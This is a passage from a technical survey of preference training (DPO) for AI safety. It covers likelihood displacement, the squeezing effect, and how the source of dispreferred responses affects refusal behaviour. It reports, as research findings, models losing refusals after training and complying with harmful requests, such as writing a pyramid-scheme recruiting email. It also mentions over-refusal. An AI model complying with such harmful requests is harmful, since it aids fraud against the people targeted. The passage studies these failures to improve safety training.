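The score is the inner product of the preferred and dispreferred responses' summed hidden states, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score predicts displacement. The formula has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with sums of hidden states in place of gradients. In the exact theorem, each inner product between hidden states has its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of these coefficients were positive on average, and set them all to one in the score.

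When Razin and colleagues ranked groups of 512 pairs by CHES score, the ranking matched the severity of displacement exactly in each model they tested. Training on high-scoring groups made the preferred responses much less likely, while training on low-scoring groups made them more likely. Response length could explain part of this. Nearly all inner products between hidden states are positive in current models, so a long dispreferred response raises the score just by adding terms. To filter safety data, they therefore used a length-normalised version of the score, which replaces each sum with an average.

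### Refusal training that made models comply

Razin and colleagues started their safety experiment with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model they were about to train, and used a judge model to label each as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, they made it the preferred response. If both had the same label, they preferred the one that a general reward model scored higher. In over 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals.

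After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Before training, Llama declined in both samples and then asked whether it could help with something else, but after training it wrote the email.

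Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choice between refusals does not explain the drop in refusal rates. Refusal rates still fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on the pairs with two refusals. Those pairs contained no compliant responses, but the model already had some tendency to comply, and training shifted probability towards compliance.

They compared three remedies. The first adds an SFT term to the loss to raise the probability of the preferred response directly. The second keeps only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The third replaces the data with "gold" pairs, each consisting of a human-labelled refusal and non-refusal from a range of other models. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses.

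| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| All pairs, with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| Lowest 5% by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger increase than with SFT term |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

The SFT term prevented displacement, but filtering improved refusals more. With filtering, the preferred responses still lost a great deal of probability, which is displacement by definition, but most of that probability must have gone to other refusals. A developer who judged these runs by the log-probability of preferred responses would therefore have ranked them wrongly.

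The evidence for filtering is weaker than it appears in the table. After exclusions, the training set had about 370 prompts, so the filtered set, at 5%, had about 18. At the stated batch size of 32, one pass takes about 12 updates on the full set and only one on the filtered set. Filtering may have helped partly because it shortened training. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs, or about two updates, worked equally well, and keeping more brought back the drop in refusals. A run on a random 5% of the pairs would separate the effect of selecting pairs from the effect of shorter training. The gold runs are also hard to compare with the others because their learning rate was one-fifth as high. The experiment measured refusals only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

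Other pairs in the dataset can make displacement worse. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that a preferred response tends to lose probability if it is also the dispreferred response to another prompt that the model represents similarly. Safety data can create this conflict by design. For example, "I can't help with that" might be the preferred answer to a request for a private person's address and the dispreferred answer to a request for the town hall's address. Both labels are correct, but training on each pair counteracts training on the other until the model represents the two prompts differently.

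### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute displacement to training that pushes down an already unlikely response. They tracked various responses similar to the preferred or dispreferred one and found that none became more likely during DPO. Because of the softmax, a step that makes one token less likely lowers its logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability. The most likely token gains the most probability, and unlikely tokens can become less likely even if training never targeted them.

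Suppose the model's most likely token has 90% of the probability, the preferred token 6%, the dispreferred token 1% and a fourth token 3%. One large step of size 2 in the logits against the dispreferred token alone raises the most likely token to 98.2% and lowers the preferred token to 1.2%. The dispreferred token had only one point to lose, so most of the eight-point gain comes from the preferred and fourth tokens. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the dispreferred response is already unlikely, so they expect it mainly with off-policy data. The most likely token may be part of an unhelpful repeated phrase.

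Razin and colleagues accept that the downward push has this effect but doubt that it explains displacement. They prove that DPO cannot lower the preferred token's probability in the setting Ren and Sutherland analyse, with one-token answers and a fixed hidden state. The upward push on the preferred token lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability. This exactly cancels the side effect of the downward push, so only the logits of the two tokens in the pair move.

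The proof doesn't settle the matter for longer responses. After the first word that differs, the model is predicting from a different context in each response, with different next-token probabilities, so the side effects need not cancel. Squeezing could therefore contribute to displacement in practice. Ren and Sutherland say their conclusions align well with those of Razin and colleagues. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which mechanism matters more in real training.

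The two explanations lead to different advice about data. If similarity is the main cause, the harmful pairs are those made of two refusals sampled from the same model, whereas if squeezing is the main cause, they are those whose dispreferred response the model would hardly ever write. The refusal experiment favours similarity, since on-policy pairs caused the damage and pairs from other models did not, though the lower learning rate for the gold pairs weakens the comparison. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, supports squeezing. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", for which the loss is already small but the push against the dispreferred response remains too strong. Both kinds of pair could well be harmful.

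### Later evidence

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that displacement is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on held-out test data, so it isn't limited to responses the model has trained on. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it, but defines it more narrowly, as the probabilities of both responses tending to zero. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as two names for one effect, although squeezing is a proposed cause of displacement. The paper traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and proposes an optimiser that damps movement along them.

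*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason why the loss doesn't discourage displacement. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 40% and the dispreferred one 10%. Changing these to 99% and 1% raises the log-ratio by 3.2. Changing them to 20% and 0.1% raises it by 3.9, so the loss is lower even though other responses now have nearly 80% of the probability. Cho and colleagues conclude that the dispreferred response dominates training, because the slope of the loss with respect to its probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. This overstates the problem, because training adjusts parameters rather than probabilities, and a very small probability changes very little when the logits change, which offsets the steep slope.

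There is much less evidence for the drop in refusal rates than for displacement in general. The evidence comes from two models with at most 8 billion parameters and one set of 450 prompts, and Razin and colleagues do not claim that the drop happens everywhere.

Researchers also disagree about whether to discard the pairs that cause displacement. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping them. Its method, MixDPO, keeps difficult pairs and trains on the data as a curriculum. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, it did better than two losses that protect the preferred response's probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also treats displacement as a critical problem and links it to similar pairs, but argues that these pairs may hold useful information even if a margin-based loss handles them badly. Neither paper bases its argument on a test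 of refusals, but filtering has a clear drawback for safety data. The CHES filter tends to remove pairs of two refusals, and only such pairs can teach a model that C is better than B.

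## Where dispreferred responses come from

A filter such as the CHES score can only choose among existing pairs. To make the pairs, a developer needs a dispreferred response for every prompt. It can come from a public dataset, the policy, another model, a special instruction or an edit to an existing response. These sources vary in cost and in which differences besides safety they introduce between the two responses. The policy learns from those differences too.

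### How a pair can give away its author

Suppose every preferred response in a dataset comes from a large commercial model and every dispreferred response comes from the policy. For the address request, the commercial model writes C (declines and helps) and the policy writes A (gives the address). The two responses also differ in style. For example, the commercial model may use more of certain openings, longer sentences or tidy lists. The harmful words change with the category of harm, but the stylistic differences recur in every pair, which makes them easy to learn.

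Small shifts in style are enough to make the loss small, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If two responses have 100 tokens each, and the policy raises the log-probability of each preferred token by 0.1 and lowers that of each dispreferred token by 0.1, the log-ratio between the responses moves by 20. At $\beta = 0.1$ that gives a margin of 2, and the weight on the pair drops from 0.5 to 0.12, which removes about three-quarters of its training signal. By then the policy may have learned only who wrote each response, not what made one of them harmful, and it could still give out addresses while writing in the preferred style.

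A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label without being the reason for it. If the person or model that labelled the pairs tended to choose responses with a certain length, layout or tone, those features can be shortcuts even when the same model wrote both responses.

### Pairs that people label

The easiest way to get dispreferred responses is to download pairs that people have already labelled. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are two public datasets of model answers to risky questions. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so the more helpful answer in a pair can also be the more harmful one, and a developer must decide which judgement defines the preferred response.

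In both BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, models wrote the answers and people labelled them. A 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, an early open chat model, wrote several answers to each BeaverTails question, as Wang, Chen and colleagues explain in *More is Less* (2025). PKU-SafeRLHF used Alpaca-based models of three sizes, so the two answers in a pair may come from different models. Knowing which model wrote an answer is a weaker clue to whether it was preferred than in the commercial-model example, because a person picked the better answer and any of the models could have written it.

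Collecting new labels is expensive and requires annotators to read a lot of harmful text. Using the public datasets avoids both problems, but their dispreferred responses contain the mistakes that Alpaca made. A newer policy probably makes different mistakes, so training it on these pairs may not improve it much.

### Samples from the policy and from other models

A developer can instead sample several responses from the policy, score them with a reward model, and use the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the dispreferred one. This requires computing time and a reward model that judges safety reliably, but no new human labels. Because both responses come from the same model, the policy can't learn to separate them by their source, though it can still learn any bias in the reward model. The samples also have to differ in safety. If the policy refuses every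 time, the reward model ranks the refusals on some other quality. This happened in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, where most of the pairs that made models comply consisted of two refusals.

Another approach is to assume that a stronger model's response is better and pair it with one from the policy or a weaker model. Wang and colleagues cite an Intel dataset in which GPT-4's responses are preferred to those of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. This avoids the expense of labelling, but the label then depends only on which model wrote the response, and nobody checks that the stronger model's response was safer.

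When a pool of models generates the responses, a reward model scores them all, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the pair. Any model can therefore supply either the preferred or the dispreferred response. If the same few models usually score highest, which model wrote a response still partly predicts its label.

### Seven recipes on the same prompts

Wang and colleagues compared these sources directly in six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each model with SFT on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, then with DPO on 10,000 pairs for three passes at $\beta = 0.1$. Every DPO run used the same 10,000 prompts, also from PKU-SafeRLHF, and only the responses changed.

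They tested the results on the first 100 prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful), and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. They also report a cruder keyword measure, in which any reply without a stock refusal phrase counts as a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates for one model and simple averages of the published rates across all six.

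| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models | Average by keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's best, by reward model | Policy's worst | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the pool | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Dataset's preferred answer | Dataset's dispreferred answer | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Best from a pool of six similar models | Worst from the pool | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
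| GPT-4o's | Policy's own | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| A larger open model's | Policy's own | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Dataset's preferred answer | Policy's own | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

Pairs that came entirely from the policy produced the lowest attack success rate, as scored by GPT-4o, for all six models. The three recipes that paired an outside response with one of the policy's own did much worse than the rest. A repeat with 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data led to the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues infer that models learn safety best from their own outputs.

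The best recipe in the table and the three worst all take their dispreferred responses from the policy, so using on-policy dispreferred responses does not guarantee a safe model. The most informative comparison is between the two recipes that use the dataset's preferred answers, because they differ only in their dispreferred responses. Replacing the dataset's dispreferred answers with the policy's own raised the attack success rate from 0.27 to 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B, and by at least 27 percentage points for every model.

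The outside model's strength doesn't explain the failure either. The dataset's answers came from Alpaca-based models, which are far weaker than GPT-4o, yet training the policy to prefer them to its own responses gave results at least as bad. In all three failed recipes, the two responses in each pair came from different models.

They also all lack a comparison of the two responses. After SFT on PKU-SafeRLHF, a policy might refuse a request that the dataset's preferred answer partly fulfils, and such a pair would train it away from refusing. Wang and colleagues describe variants in which a reward model picks the better of the outside response and the policy's own. Wrong labels and mixed authorship may both have contributed, and results for those variants would help to separate their effects, but the full results table doesn't include them.

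### Separability and the search for the shortcut

To find out why some recipes failed, Wang and colleagues examined two. One treated GPT-4o's responses as preferred and the policy's own as dispreferred, and the other used the policy's own samples, ranked by a reward model. With GPT-4o's responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there, whereas with the policy's own samples it fell slowly and remained fairly high. Because a loss near zero means a weight near zero, most of the training on GPT-4o's responses had hardly any effect.

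They then trained a linear classifier to tell preferred responses from dispreferred ones. Such a classifier takes a weighted sum of a response's measured features, so it succeeds only if simple cues separate the two groups. For the GPT-4o pairs, its scores clustered near 1 for preferred responses and near 0 for dispreferred ones, with almost no overlap. For the policy's own pairs, the scores overlapped much more.

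Across models and recipes, attack success was high when the classifier's loss was very low, lowest when the loss was moderate, and somewhat higher again when the loss was high. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy can rely on style when pairs are too easy to separate, and that pairs too hard to separate carry a weak or contradictory signal about safety.

That explanation fits the loss curves, but separability alone can't identify a shortcut. If every preferred response in a dataset refused and every dispreferred one complied, the two would also be easy to separate, but by a difference that is relevant to safety. A better check would be to train the classifier on harmless answers by the same two authors to harmless prompts. If it could then sort the safety pairs, it would be relying on differences between the authors. The pattern across recipes is also hard to interpret, because the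 recipes whose responses are easiest to separate are the ones in which nobody compared the responses.

Wang and colleagues tested three possible shortcuts in the pairs that used the dataset's answer as the preferred response and the policy's own answer as the dispreferred one. Without any control, the attack success rate was 0.51.

- **Length.** The policy's responses were much longer than the dataset's. After Wang and colleagues equalised the average lengths, the rate was 0.49.
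- **Format.** The policy's responses contained stray markup, speaker labels and list symbols. Removing them gave a rate of 0.60.
- **Relevance.** GPT-4 rated how closely each response addressed its prompt, and they kept only pairs with equal ratings. The rate was 0.53.

With 100 test prompts, chance alone could produce differences of this size, so none of the controls had a clear effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that more complex features are responsible. But they removed the cues one at a time, so the policy could have relied on those that remained. Matching average lengths also leaves length differences within individual pairs. None of the three controls would remove wrong labels, which makes them a more plausible part of the explanation.

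### How far the comparison can be trusted

The small test set also affects the main comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B, the policy's own pairs give 0.16 and human-labelled pairs give 0.27, a gap of just under two standard errors if the two sets of replies are treated as independent. The gap between 0.16 and 0.56 is more than six standard errors. The evidence against the three mixed recipes is therefore strong, but the evidence for the policy's own pairs having an advantage over human-labelled ones comes mainly from its appearing in all six models.

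The ranking also depends on a single judge, GPT-4o. By the keyword measure, the pool of 11 models did as well as the policy's own pairs on one model and better on the other five. But the keyword measure is unreliable here. For one Mistral model trained on human-labelled pairs, it gave an attack success rate of 0.90, while GPT-4o gave 0.04 and an average harmfulness score of 1.41. Most of the replies were evidently harmless but lacked the stock phrases the keyword measure looks for. GPT-4o is the better judge of harm, though a second capable judge would have made the result more reliable.

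Two omissions matter more to someone choosing a recipe. Wang and colleagues don't report the models' attack success rate before DPO, so readers can't tell whether the mixed recipes made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer. They also didn't test for over-refusal, which may be common in some of the safest models.

They describe the failure as specific to safety because, when they trained on ordinary prompts, the choice of recipe hardly changed average scores on five general tests. Some individual scores changed a lot, however. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 0.47 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, after training on the original general dataset, but 0.37 after training to prefer GPT-4o's responses to its own. A higher score on another test, TruthfulQA, nearly cancelled the drop in the average.

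### One model under two instructions

A single model can write both the preferred and the dispreferred response if it receives a different instruction for each. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) call their version *RLCD*, for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation. One instruction encourages a response that follows a given principle, such as harmlessness, and the other encourages a response that breaks it. The instruction determines the label, so no person or model has to judge the responses. They used the pairs to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, but the pairs could also be used directly for DPO.

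Each pair requires only two generations. Contrasting instructions also push the responses further apart than two ordinary samples would be, which makes the label more likely to be right. But a response written to break a principle may be a caricature. It might include a statement of bad intent or have a hostile tone, whereas a policy that gives out someone's address usually does so politely. Training could then teach the policy to avoid the hostile tone.

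Li and colleagues avoided this problem in the pairs for Bilibili's Index model, described earlier, by using a special instruction only for the preferred response. The dispreferred responses are the model's natural mistakes. DPO leaves the special instruction out, so the policy learns to behave as if it were always there.

They attributed the problem with human-written refusals to the refusals' low probability under the SFT model, but the example pair in their report suggests another cause. In response to a request about malicious software, the human wrote a stock apology that would fit any request, which is B in the terms used here. The model's refusal, which is close to C, states what it won't help with, explains the harm and the legal position, and suggests ways to protect a computer.

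Since the human refusals came from a fixed collection, similar sentences probably appeared as the preferred response to many different prompts. Training a model to favour a refusal that fits any request could make it refuse harmless requests too, even if it was already likely to produce that refusal. A fair test would compare a human-written C with a self-generated C. Li and colleagues don't report one, so their experience is good evidence against stock refusals but weaker evidence against human writing in general.

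The scheme with human-written refusals resembles the worst recipe in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, since both contrast outside responses with the policy's own. Yet the Index model refused too much, while the models in the other study complied too often, probably because the outside responses differed in content. If every outside response is a refusal, a policy that imitates them will refuse more. Many of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF are not refusals, so a policy can imitate their style without becoming safer.

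### Revising a response

A model's original response and its revision can serve as a preference pair, with the original as the dispreferred response. Because a revision can keep most of the original, the two can differ in fewer ways than two independently written responses. In Constitutional AI, a model criticised its own response to a harmful request using a written principle, then rewrote it. Anthropic used the rewritten responses for SFT rather than pairing them with the originals, and made its preference pairs separately by having a model compare two samples.

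*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) built a dataset this way and named the method CLAIR. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 general prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo lightly revised each answer to make it clearer, more accurate and more engaging. Each pair therefore requires one answer from the policy and one revision from a stronger model.

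The table compares CLAIR with three other datasets built on the same prompts. The first contained pairs of samples from the policy, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo. The second contained ranked samples from other models. The third paired the policy's answer, as the dispreferred response, with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch. The table shows how much each dataset changed the score on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. "Shared tokens" is the share of a pair's distinct tokens that appear in both responses, averaged over the dataset.

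| Pairs | Shared tokens | DPO, June | DPO, August | Best training method, June | Best training method, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision preferred to original (CLAIR) | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Policy's samples, ranked | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Other models' samples, ranked | 18% | +1.10 | +4.30 | +2.70 | +4.80 |
| Stronger model preferred to policy | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 | +2.45 | +5.05 |

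The last row, from a test unrelated to safety, supports the findings of Wang and colleagues. DPO with the stronger model's answers as the preferred responses made the policy worse, but SFT on those answers alone gave the improvements in the last two columns. The damage therefore came from contrasting the answers with the policy's own. GPT-4 Turbo also produced CLAIR's preferred responses, by revision, but DPO on them did not make the policy worse, presumably because a revision keeps much of the original wording.

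CLAIR had its large lead only with a loss that explicitly raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. With plain DPO, ranked samples from the policy did better on the June test and about equally well on the August one. The figures for every dataset are also inflated, because each comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by its score on the test itself. Averaged over all 18 checkpoints, DPO on CLAIR pairs lowered the June score by 1.68 points.

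Revision can also introduce shortcuts such as length, since a reviser that tries to make answers clearer and more engaging tends to add text. After DPO on CLAIR pairs, the policy's responses were 966 characters longer on average, compared with 341 characters longer after DPO on the ranked samples. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the reviser not to lengthen responses.

During training, the margins on held-out pairs followed very similar curves for CLAIR and for the stronger model's answers, even though one dataset improved the model and the other made it worse. A developer therefore could not have detected the harm by watching the margin.

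None of these experiments tested revision on harmful requests, and it may work less well for some of those requests. If a long answer about household chemicals contains one dangerous step, a reviser can remove that step and leave the rest, so the pair differs mainly in the harmful content. But in response A the address is the entire answer, so the reviser has to write a new response, which also differs in style.

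### Putting a known error into a good response

Developers can also revise a good response to add a specific kind of mistake. They then know what is wrong with the dispreferred response, and can make sure the dataset covers every type of error. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SaFeR-ToolKit* with models that process images as well as text. Their models write out a series of labelled reasoning steps before answering, which might include checking what an image shows, assessing the user's intent and deciding whether to refuse. The researchers call these steps "virtual tools", though each is only a piece of text.

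They defined five types of error:

- The response omits a necessary step.
- It uses a step that doesn't suit the task.
- The content of a step doesn't match its label.
- A step contains invented or false information.
- Consecutive steps don't follow from one another.

Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the good responses, then inserted an error of a randomly chosen type into 3,000 of them. These flawed responses were used to fine-tune a small model with 3 billion parameters, which then wrote the dispreferred response in all 18,654 DPO pairs. This saves many calls to Gemini but loses much of the precision that made the idea attractive, because the small model sees only the prompt. It doesn't edit the preferred response, and nothing specifies which error it should make.

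Gemini wrote all the preferred responses and a far smaller model wrote all the dispreferred ones, which could teach the policy to recognise which model wrote a response. Even so, the DPO stage improved on SFT. For the 3-billion-parameter policy, the average share of answers that GPT-5-mini gave its top safety rating rose from 65.9% to 70.8%, and the share with the top helpfulness rating rose from 50.4% to 58.0%. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the safety share rose from 73.2% to 77.0% and the helpfulness share from 61.6% to 73.2%.

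Mixed authorship therefore doesn't always make training fail. One possible reason is that SFT had already trained the policy on responses that Gemini helped to write, so the policy had less of that style left to copy. Xu and colleagues didn't compare their pairs with pairs from any other source, so we can't tell from the gains whether deliberate errors worked better than ordinary samples from the policy would have.

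### The model's own failed attempts

A policy's natural mistakes are easiest to use when there is a correct answer to check them against. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail model from the Chinese company Ant Group that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. After SFT, the researchers had a model with 4 billion parameters judge each training example three times, then treated the example according to how many judgements were correct.

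| Correct judgements | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Three | No further training |
| One or two | DPO, with correct attempts preferred to incorrect ones |
| None | SFT on a worked explanation of the right answer |

The same model writes both attempts in a DPO pair, for the same task and in the same format. The attempts differ in their reasoning and verdict, so the policy has little else to learn from. If the model makes no correct attempt at an example, it has no preferred response of its own to pair, so the example goes to SFT instead.

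The number of attempts needed to produce a pair depends on how often the model is right. As with the groups of samples in GRPO, mixed results become rare when the model almost always succeeds. Three attempts include both a correct and an incorrect one in 75% of cases if the model is right half the time, but in only 3% if it is right 99% of the time. A good classifier therefore needs many attempts to produce a few pairs, but those pairs come from cases it still sometimes gets wrong. The method also depends on accurate reference labels, because a wrong label turns a correct attempt into a dispreferred response.

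Liu and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the model flags. SFT on the persistent failures raised the average F1 from 0.860 to 0.864, and DPO then raised it to 0.878. On the over-refusal prompts in XSTest, SFT on the failures lowered F1 from 0.936 to 0.867, and DPO brought it back to 0.929. Part of DPO's gain therefore came from repairing damage done by SFT. They did not run DPO on pairs from another source, so the advantage of using the model's own mistakes remains plausible but untested.

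Dispreferred responses are harder to identify for a chat model, because a reply to a user has no reference label. A developer could have a judge model mark each sample as acceptable or not and keep only the prompts that have samples of both kinds. For the address request, a judge that checks only for disclosure would mark both B and C as acceptable. The developer could then pair either of them with A, but could not use these labels to produce a pair that prefers C to B.

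## Choosing how close the two responses should be

Most sources of dispreferred responses offer several candidates for each prompt, so a developer must decide how close the dispreferred response should be to the preferred one. Research gives conflicting advice. Work on contrastive learning, in which a model learns to tell matching items from non-matching ones, has long favoured hard negatives, which are non-matching items that closely resemble the matching ones. A model learning to recognise huskies gains more from a picture of a wolf than from a picture of a teapot, which it can already tell apart from a husky. *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to preference training and cites earlier work on hard negatives by Robinson and others.

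The DPO loss favours pairs of similar responses, since a pair that the policy separates easily soon has almost no weight. But likelihood displacement is a reason to avoid such pairs, because it is most severe for pairs with high CHES scores, whose two responses the model represents similarly. Some of this conflict is only apparent, because researchers use "hard negative" to mean different things.

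### Four measures of difficulty

A dispreferred response can be hard in any of these senses:

- A reward model scores it highly, even though another response is better.
- The policy is likely to write it.
- It shares most of its wording with the preferred response, or the model represents the two similarly.
- Its score is close to the preferred response's score. Papers often call this a small margin, but it is a gap between external scores. The margin in the DPO loss is zero for every pair at the start of training, so nobody can sort pairs by it beforehand.

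These measures give different results even for the address request. Suppose we add two responses, D and E. D copies C (declines and helps) word for word but inserts the street address in the middle. E gives the person's phone number instead of her address. The table uses the earlier invented rewards and shares for A (gives the address), B (refuses flatly) and C, and adds invented values for D and E. Bold marks the hardest pair on each measure.

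| Pair | Reward of dispreferred response | Reward gap | Dispreferred response's share of the policy's samples | Shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C preferred to B | **1** | 1 | 30% | Opening words |
| C preferred to A | 0 | 2 | **60%** | Almost none |
| C preferred to D | 0 | 2 | Under 1% | **Nearly all** |
| A preferred to E | −0.1 | **0.1** | Under 1% | Almost none |

Ranking the pairs by reward or by reward gap gives the same order as long as the preferred response stays the same. The two rankings differ in the last row, where both responses disclose private information and raters can barely tell which is worse. Training on that pair would teach the policy to give out addresses rather than phone numbers. Such pairs arise when a developer samples twice on a hostile prompt and both samples are harmful.

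### Sampling near misses by reward

Zou and colleagues object to losses that learn a full ranking of responses for much the same reason: the policy also learns to prefer a somewhat harmful response to a very harmful one. Their method, hard preference sampling (HPS), keeps one preferred response for each prompt and treats all the others as dispreferred. If $r_i$ is the reward of dispreferred response $i$, HPS draws one of them with probability

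$$q_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}$$

and trains on the resulting pair. The number $\gamma$ controls how strongly the draw favours high rewards. With C preferred and A and B as the candidates, HPS draws B 73% of the time at $\gamma = 1$, over 99% at $\gamma = 5$ and under 1% at $\gamma = -5$. Because it draws only one response, a run took about 64 hours, against 63 for ordinary DPO and 168 for a full-ranking loss.

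Of the experiments on hard negatives covered here, only the one by Zou and colleagues used safety data. They trained Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's comparisons and on PKU-SafeRLHF, adding 100 responses per prompt generated by another Llama-based model. Although they define $\gamma$ as greater than 1, they raised it in steps from −5 to 5 during training. The policy was therefore trained on the worst responses first and the near misses last, so the results reflect this easy-to-hard curriculum as well as the hard negatives.

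On Anthropic's comparisons, HPS moved the log-ratio between the two responses by 2.72 in favour of the preferred one, against 0.35 for DPO. Multiplying these by the $\beta$ used, 0.1, gives margins of only 0.27 and 0.03. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both methods moved the log-ratio towards the rejected response, HPS by 5.36 and DPO by 5.44. A separate reward model gave the two methods' outputs almost equal scores on Anthropic's data (0.430 and 0.431) and gave HPS a slightly lower score on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.407 against 0.417).

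A larger margin doesn't necessarily mean fewer harmful answers, although Zou and colleagues interpret it that way, because the margin can grow while a harmful response outside the pair gains probability. The form of the loss may also explain some of the growth. The general HPS loss multiplies the dispreferred term by the number $N$ of dispreferred responses. If training samples one of these responses and keeps the factor $N$, the loss becomes $-\log \sigma(m_\theta - \log N)$. At $N = 99$, the weight on a pair then stays above one half until the margin reaches 4.6, even if the developer picks the negatives at random.

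Direct comparisons of the outputs are better evidence. With a large Qwen model as the judge, HPS beat DPO on 59% of Anthropic's prompts and lost on 14%, with similar results on PKU-SafeRLHF. Twenty people who rated answers to 30 prompts gave HPS 3.93 out of 5 and DPO 3.82. But both comparisons measure overall quality, and the main experiments don't count harmful answers or over-refusals.

### Which sample to reject from a large pool

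Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test on general chat data in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. For each prompt, they sampled 200 responses from the policy, scored them with a reward model, and computed the mean reward $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. They then picked the lowest-scoring response, the highest-scoring one, and the ones closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 kinds of pair that these seven responses can form.

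The table shows the results when the preferred response is the best of the 200. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. A judge model compares each model's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference system. The "base" models had been trained only with SFT on a public chat dataset, while the "instruct" models were finished chat models.

| Dispreferred response | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B instruct | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B instruct |
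|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| Nearest μ − 2σ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| Nearest μ − σ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Nearest μ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| Nearest μ + σ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| Nearest μ + 2σ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Rejecting the response nearest $\mu - 2\sigma$ worked best for all four models, though for the Llama models an average response did almost as well. The near misses by reward, in the bottom row, were by far the worst choice. Training on them raised the score of the instruct version of Llama by only about two points, from 23.8 before DPO. The advantage of moderate difficulty also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that attack success was lowest for moderately separable safety pairs.

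The size of the pool determines whether this rule differs from rejecting the worst sample. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 200 samples is on average about 2.75 standard deviations below the mean. On average, between four and five of the 200 fall below $\mu - 2\sigma$, so the rule skips the few worst samples. The lowest of eight samples is on average only about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and the chance that any of the eight falls below $\mu - 2\sigma$ is 17%, so the response nearest $\mu - 2\sigma$ is nearly always the worst one.

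The same calculation partly explains why larger pools didn't help when Xiao and colleagues always paired the best sample with the worst. These are their results for Llama-3-8B instruct, next to the expected position of the worst sample.

| Samples per prompt | Expected position of the lowest | Win rate, best preferred to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | μ − 1.16σ | 45.2 |
| 20 | μ − 1.87σ | 46.9 |
| 60 | μ − 2.32σ | 43.0 |
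| 200 | μ − 2.75σ | 43.1 |
| 400 | μ − 2.97σ | 42.0 |

The win rate peaks at 20 samples, where the worst response lies close to $\mu - 2\sigma$. Xiao and colleagues also tried rejecting the responses nearest $\mu - 3\sigma$ and $\mu - 4\sigma$, and found no real difference from rejecting the worst response. With 200 draws from a normal distribution, usually none fall below $\mu - 3\sigma$, so all three rules mostly select the same response.

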